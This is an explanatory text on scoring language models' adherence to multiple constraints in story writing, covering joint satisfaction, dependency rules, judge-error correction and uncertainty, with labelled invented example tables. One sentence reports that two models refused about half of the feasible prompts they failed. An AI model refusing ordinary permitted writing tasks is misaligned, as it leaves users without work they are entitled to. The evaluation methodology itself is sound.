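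For the matched versions, take 30 stories and write four copies of each: dull or fine prose, with the keeper silent or speaking one line. The line should be the same in both speaking copies and come in the same scene. If a model does the rewriting, someone has to go through the checklist again, since a livelier version of chapter 4 may have lost its date. The results might look like these invented ones:

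| Version | Judge reports speech | Average quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dull, silent | 1 of 30 | 2.1 |
| Dull, speaks | 27 of 30 | 2.1 |
| Fine, silent | 1 of 30 | 4.4 |
| Fine, speaks | 21 of 30 | 4.3 |

The judge catches 90% of the violations in dull prose and 70% in fine prose, so good writing seems to hide some of them. The quality score barely changes when the keeper breaks the rule by speaking, which is appropriate for a single line. If the score fell from 4.4 to 3.5, the judge would probably be lowering it because the rule was broken, though a reader should first check that the line doesn't spoil the scene.

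Thirty stories are hardly enough for this test. If the dull and fine copies were independent samples, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 20 points. With 100 stories and the same rates, the margin would be about 11 points.

### When to combine the two numbers

A single score makes sense when someone has to make a single choice. The teacher can read only one story to the class, and a training method needs one reward for each text. Combining the constraint and quality scores then requires deciding how much quality is worth giving up to meet one more constraint.

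Suppose satisfaction has weight w, quality has weight 1 − w, and each score runs from 0 to 1. The dull story scores 1 for satisfaction and 0.4 for quality, so its overall score is w + 0.4(1 − w). The fine story scores 0.9 on both, so its overall score is 0.9 for any w. The dull story scores higher only if w is greater than 5/6. Someone who says that satisfaction and quality matter equally is therefore favouring the fine story, perhaps without realising it.

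Researchers often set how much constraint adherence counts toward overall quality without discussing it. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, three linguists rated responses for constraint adherence, helpfulness and overall quality. In all eight rows of results, the overall score equals the average of the other two, to two decimal places. The paper's method raised GPT-4o's overall score from 3.68 to 4.33, but most of that gain came from adherence, which rose by 1.08 points while helpfulness rose by only 0.22.

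Atmakuru and colleagues multiply coherence by the share of constraints met. A story that scores 0.9 for coherence and meets half its constraints gets 0.45, and so does one that scores 0.5 and meets 90%. Multiplying prevents a model from doing well by ignoring one of the two, but it can still reward a violation that neither score covers. With 39 constraints, OLMo Instruct scored 0.37 and an earlier version of the same model scored 0.33. OLMo Instruct's stories had a median length of 843 words, although the prompt asked for about 500, and the researchers suspect that the extra room explains its higher score.

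The person who will use the text should decide how much quality can make up for a broken constraint. The teacher may find it hard to name a weight, but she can say whether she would accept one shout from the keeper to get the better story. If the lesson is about how a character can communicate without speaking, she would refuse however good the story is, and the silence should be a condition that a story has to meet before its quality counts. She might still forgive a missing date, so her decision about one constraint doesn't carry over to the others.

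Benchmark designers can't ask every user how to weight constraint satisfaction against quality, but they can publish both scores and the range of weights over which a ranking holds. Here, the fine story ranks first at every weight below 5/6, which is more informative than a combined score.

### Constraints that are about quality

One objection is that some constraints can't be separated from quality. If a teacher asks for a moving story, a reader who decides whether it is moving is already judging how good it is. Comparing versions that differ only in whether they meet the constraint doesn't help either, since taking the feeling out of a story usually makes it worse.

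This is true of "make it moving", but not of most of the list. A reader doesn't need an opinion of the prose to decide whether the keeper speaks. The darkening mood is in between, because events can grow steadily worse in a badly written story, but weak prose may keep readers from feeling it. If the whole instruction were "write a good story", satisfaction and quality would be the same thing, and scoring them separately would add nothing.

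Even "moving" only partly overlaps with quality. A child's clumsy letter to a dead grandparent can move readers more than a polished story does. The checker can ask several readers what they felt and at which passage, before asking whether they thought the story was well written. A scale with described levels would probably work better than a yes or no. Wen and colleagues found that judges fell furthest behind people on constraints about style and social situation, and they suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may suit these constraints badly.

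Any remaining overlap between the checklist and the quality score can count twice. If "moving" is the eleventh item on the checklist and readers also rate stories that move them highly for quality, a moving story gains on both scores. The checker can leave emotional effect out of the quality prompt, or keep it and report the satisfaction rate both with and without the eleventh item.

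## Combining verdicts into scores and comparing models

A test of 30 lighthouse stories with ten constraints each produces 300 verdicts. The satisfaction rate is the share of individual constraints that the texts meet. If the stories meet 204 of the 300 constraints, the satisfaction rate is 68%. Joint satisfaction is the share of texts that meet all their constraints. If four of the 30 stories meet all ten, joint satisfaction is 13%.

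A developer can use the satisfaction rate to see how often a model violates constraints. Joint satisfaction, which requires a text to meet every constraint, matters more to a teacher who wants to print a story without editing it.

### How the two rates are related

If a model met each of ten constraints with a probability of 68%, independently of the others, it would meet all ten in about 2% of its texts (0.68¹⁰). Real constraints aren't independent, so if a model meets 68% of the constraints on average, the share of its texts that meet all ten could be anywhere from 0% to 68%. It would be 0% if every text missed about three constraints, and 68% if 32% of the texts missed all ten and the rest missed none.

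Differences in difficulty between instructions raise joint satisfaction. Suppose the model meets 96% of the constraints in half the instructions and 40% in the other half. The overall rate is still 68%, but about 33% of the texts meet all ten constraints, nearly all of them written for the easier instructions. Differences in difficulty between the constraints within each instruction lower joint satisfaction. If every text has five constraints that the model meets 96% of the time and five that it meets 40% of the time, only 0.8% of texts meet all ten.

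Constraints also fail together when a single problem violates several of them. A story that stops after chapter 6 misses the required chapter count, and probably also the word count and the hint required in the ending. The only safe way to find how many texts meet every constraint is therefore to count them.

### What happens as constraints are added

Yun, Peng and Shang (2025) tested models on about 80 constraints at a time in *ULTRABENCH*. They started from web texts of 256 to 2,048 tokens, listed features such as the number of sentences, and used a program to edit the texts to satisfy further rules. Code checks about 75 of the constraints in each instruction, and a model judge checks the other five, which cover features such as tone and theme. The edited text meets all the code-checked constraints, so it is always possible to satisfy them together.

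When the prompt listed all the constraints together, seven models met 70% to 80% of the code-checked ones. Joint satisfaction was zero for every model, and it stayed at zero with four other ways of presenting the constraints. This was almost inevitable, because a model that met each constraint independently at GPT-4.1's rate of 80% would produce a perfect text less than once in ten million attempts. To get half its texts fully right, it would need to meet about 99.1% of the constraints. With this many constraints, joint satisfaction doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones. The outputs were also limited to 2,048 tokens, so many were probably too short to count as long-form.

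*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types and all checked by code. On average, the satisfaction rate fell from 71% with one constraint to 41% with eight, while joint satisfaction fell from 71% to 5.7%. The best model, GPT-5.5, dropped below 50% joint satisfaction at seven constraints, and twelve of the models dropped below it at three or fewer.

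The paper's fitted curve is smooth, although the paper calls the decline a phase transition, a term for an abrupt change such as water freezing. With k constraints, joint satisfaction is close to e^(−0.376k), so each extra constraint lowers it by about 31% of its previous value. The paper's threshold is the point where a model drops below 50%, and a cut-off of 80% or 20% would move it.

Vasileva also reports that failures within a response are nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07. There are exceptions, such as a rule about sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word. A wrong number of sentences breaks both, and their failures had a correlation of 0.50. Assuming independence also predicts the pooled results badly. Raising 40.7%, the exact rate at eight constraints, to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the observed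 5.7%. Doing this calculation for each model and then averaging gives about 1.5%, because GPT-5.5 is much better than the others. Differences between prompts probably explain much of the remaining gap.

Some failures had little to do with handling several constraints at once. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its output limit was raised from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the feasible prompts they failed. The target lengths were only 40 to 60 words, so the curve may look quite different for a 4,000-word story.

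Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third by joint satisfaction and eleventh by satisfaction rate, but the two averages seem to weight prompts differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 22.4% on both, which would be possible with the same weights only if every response met all of its constraints or none. The satisfaction rate probably pools all the constraints, as InFoBench's score does, so prompts with many constraints count more. This lowers Gemini's rate, because it met 90.5% of constraints in prompts with one constraint and 17.9% in prompts with twelve.

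Sometimes the scoring rule is unclear. The data company Surge AI built ComplexConstraints from 75 workplace tasks, such as staff schedules, with about 21 checklist items each. It reports that top models score under 40% but doesn't explain how it combines the items into a score. If a task counts only when every item passes, a model that scores 40% could be meeting about 96% of the items, assuming items pass or fail independently. If the score is the share of items met, the same model meets only 40% of them. An all-or-nothing rule seems likelier, since an untrained model with 4 billion parameters met 57.9% of the items on a companion set, though that set may be easier.

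### Dependent constraints and priorities

Some constraints deserve credit only if the text has met another one, such as the keeper's silence, which means nothing in a story without a keeper. ComplexBench, which Wen, Ke and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024), introduced, handles this by recording which questions depend on which. If r is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the adjusted answer to question q is

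r′(q) = r(q) × the product of r(p) over every question p that q depends on.

A question therefore fails if any question it depends on fails. In one example, the model has to describe the *Mona Lisa* and then give its year, background and impact, in that order, and ten questions cover the response. If the response omits only the year, two questions fail directly. The four questions about the background and impact also fail because they depend on the year, so the score is 4/10 instead of 8/10. This is harsh if the background and impact are accurate, but the rule makes more sense for the missing keeper.

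Wen and colleagues compared the scores with people's preferences on 500 pairs of responses. Agreement was 61.4% with the dependency rule and 57.4% without it. The gain is 20 pairs, which is modest evidence that the rule helps.

*CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ranks constraints by importance instead. Each of its 1,000 Chinese instructions has primary and secondary constraints, and a response passes if it meets every primary constraint and more than 60% of the secondary ones. This threshold is based on user feedback. It is stricter than it sounds because instructions have only 2.4 secondary constraints on average. With two secondary constraints, a response must meet both, and with three it can miss one.

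The order of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 depends on the scoring rule. GPT-4o, which was also the judge, fully satisfied 65.3% of the instructions and DeepSeek-V3 64.8%, but under the priority rule DeepSeek-V3 led by 74.0% to 73.5%. Each gap is five instructions out of 1,000, which is too small to rank the models.

The choice of rule can matter much more than that. Suppose two models each write ten lighthouse stories. Model A writes six perfect stories and four with no keeper and no hint of a lie. Those four fail questions 4 and 8, but they pass question 5 because a missing keeper can't speak, and question 9 because a story with no lie doesn't reveal one. Model B's only mistake is leaving one chapter without a date in every story. The teacher decides that question 5 depends on question 4 and question 9 on question 8. Her lesson is about characters who communicate without speaking, so she makes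 questions 4 and 5 primary.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rate | 92% | 90% |
| Joint satisfaction | 60% | 0% |
| Satisfaction rate with dependencies | 84% | 90% |
| Primary and secondary constraints | 60% | 100% |

Model A wins under the first two rules and loses under the others. If the teacher can generate several stories and pick one, she should use model A. If she gets only one story and doesn't mind adding a date, model B is safer.

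### Partial credit and averages

Partial credit can change a score considerably. *Suri*'s readers found that one model fully met 67% of its constraints and partly met 17%. Its score is 67% if partly met constraints count as failures, 75.5% if they get half credit and 84% if they count as successes. Publishing the share of each label lets others apply their own rule.

When a constraint sets a target count, a natural partial score is how close the text comes to the target, but this can make results look better than they are. Vasileva gives a 48-word text a score of about 0.96 against a target of 50 words, although the text fails the constraint. On one type of constraint, the partial scores averaged 78.6%, while only 28.4% of responses passed.

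For n scores x₁ to xₙ, the harmonic mean, which *LongWeave* uses, is

n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ).

A combined score that becomes zero when any one measure is zero works for two or three measures that are all essential. It is a poor choice for ten separate constraints, because a zero on one overrides the model's results on the other nine.

Weights can matter more than the type of average. When Yun and colleagues trained a small Llama model on their data, its pass rate on code-checked constraints rose from 70.8% to 75.9%, while its pass rate on judged constraints fell from 83.0% to 58.5%. The pooled rate rises from about 71% to 75% because judged constraints make up only 6% of the total. The harmonic mean of the two rates falls from 76% to 66%. Their ordinary average falls by about as much, so the reversal comes from weighting the two kinds of constraint equally.

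### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All these scores treat the verdicts as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adjust for a judge's errors with a formula from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula needs two rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of constraints the text really meets that the judge passes.
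- Specificity is the share of constraints the text really breaks that the judge fails.

The judge's observed pass rate combines correct passes with mistaken ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 passes 85% of the constraints, the corrected rate is 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. The same judge would overstate a weak model's rate by much more, reporting 67.5% when the true rate is 50%. It also makes models look more alike, since true rates of 80% and 60% would appear as 84% and 73%. Judges in *MCJudgeBench* often passed constraints that a response met only in part, a mistake that lowers specificity.

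The correction adds uncertainty, because people have to estimate both error rates from a labelled sample. If that sample has m₁ met and m₀ broken constraints, and the judge gives n verdicts, the standard error of the corrected rate is roughly

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1),

where p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. In the 85% example, with 300 independent verdicts and human labels for 150 met and 50 broken constraints, it is 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 for the uncorrected rate. Running the judge on more texts can't bring it below 3.5 points without more human labels.

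The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. For a judge that passes everything, they add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is only slightly above 1, a small error in either rate greatly changes the result.

The error rates used in the correction also have to match the judge's error rates on the texts being scored. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.90 on planted violations, which are easy to spot, but 0.60 on natural ones. Correcting with 0.90 then moves an observed 85% to 88%, further from the true 82%.

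Comparisons can be badly wrong if the judge's error rates differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on biology questions in which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for Gemma, compared with 1.38 for Qwen.

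Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better. Another method, PPI++, starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts to refine the estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. These were exam questions, but a judge of stories could have the same problem if it overlooks more violations in good prose, because its error rates would then depend on how well each model writes.

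Correcting the satisfaction rate doesn't correct joint satisfaction, because small errors add up when a story must pass every check. Correcting joint satisfaction requires separately measuring the judge's error rates on whether whole stories meet every constraint.

### Why 300 verdicts are not 300 samples

Verdicts on the same story tend to go together, so each extra one adds less information than a verdict on a new story would. If every story has m constraints and any two verdicts on the same story have a correlation of ρ, then N verdicts carry about as much information as

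N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 30 stories with ten constraints each and a correlation of 0.2, that is 300 / 2.8, or about 107. At a satisfaction rate of 68%, the standard error rises from 2.7 to 4.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 77%.

When every story has the same number of constraints, a checker can estimate the standard error without knowing the correlation, by calculating each story's satisfaction rate, taking the standard deviation of the 30 rates and dividing by √30.

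Adding stories helps much more than adding constraints. With the same correlation, 600 verdicts from 30 stories with twenty constraints each would be equivalent to only 125 independent verdicts, and no number of extra constraints could raise that above 150. Sixty stories with ten constraints each would also give 600 verdicts, equivalent to 214 independent ones.

When a test asks several questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage can raise the standard error by an amount that depends on the data. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports that it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on the reading test DROP, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H.

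The choice of judge and the wording of its prompt add uncertainty beyond that from the choice of texts. In two applications in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for such factors. Running a second judge and a reworded prompt on some of the stories would show how much these choices matter.

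*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines uncertainty about texts with uncertainty about the judge. A model judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The researchers drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and recalculated the corrected rate. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as their interval. The same method works for the lighthouse stories if the checker draws whole stories instead of single verdicts.

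### Repeated generation and paired comparison

For tests that run each prompt several times, as VOLTBench does, Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts. If B is the variance between instructions, W the variance between runs of the same instruction, n the number of instructions and K the number of runs of each, the variance of the average is

(B + W/K) / n.

Extra runs reduce only W/K. If W is twice B, two runs per instruction cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Running 30 instructions five times each still gives a sample of 30 instructions, so the checker should average each instruction's runs before calculating the standard error. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes how the model behaves.

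Repeated runs can be summarised by their average, by whether at least one succeeds, or by whether all succeed. If a model has a 60% chance of writing a perfect story on each independent run, at least one of five runs will succeed 99% of the time, and all five will succeed only 8% of the time. But real runs aren't independent. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts per prompt, the improvement was about two-fifths of what we would expect if runs were independent, because the models tended to repeat their failures.

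When two models write stories for the same instructions, the checker should subtract one score from the other for each instruction and analyse the differences. Some instructions are hard for both models, and subtracting removes much of that shared difficulty. If the models' scores have standard errors of s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, the standard error of the difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2c·s₁·s₂).

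If two models' scores each have a standard error of 4.5 points and their correlation is 0.5, a paired analysis gives a standard error of 4.5 points for the difference between them. An unpaired analysis, which treats the two sets of stories as unrelated, gives 6.4 points. A lead of 10 points would be statistically significant in the paired analysis but not in the unpaired one.

Averaging over repeated answers makes a paired comparison of models more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points without averaging and 1 to 2 points with it.

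Thirty instructions are still too few to detect small differences. With the spread in this example, having an 80% chance of detecting a real gap takes about 48 instructions if the gap is 10 points and about 190 if it is 5. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates sample sizes like these and adjusts for the number of comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would probably look different at the usual 5% level.

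### What to report

Fiedler recommends stating whether scores are raw or corrected, giving the judge's error rates, and weakening the claim when those rates are high. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions, so readers can see how many independent samples there are. A full report on one model's lighthouse stories might contain these invented entries.

| What to disclose | Example |
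|---|---|
| Texts | 30 instructions, one story each, 3,600 to 4,400 words, no refusals or unfinished stories |
| Scoring rule | All constraints weigh the same, "partly met" counts as not met, and no constraint depends on another |
| Raw results | Satisfaction rate 68%, joint satisfaction 13% (4 of 30) |
| Uncertain verdicts | 6 of 300, counted as not met |
| Judge | Model version and full prompt, with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.60 from human labels for 150 met and 50 broken constraints in this model's stories |
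| Corrected satisfaction rate | 51%, with a 95% interval of 31% to 71% that allows for correlated verdicts and the labelled sample |
| Comparisons | The paired difference from each rival, its interval, and the number of comparisons made |
| Data | Every story, checklist and verdict, so that others can apply a different rule |
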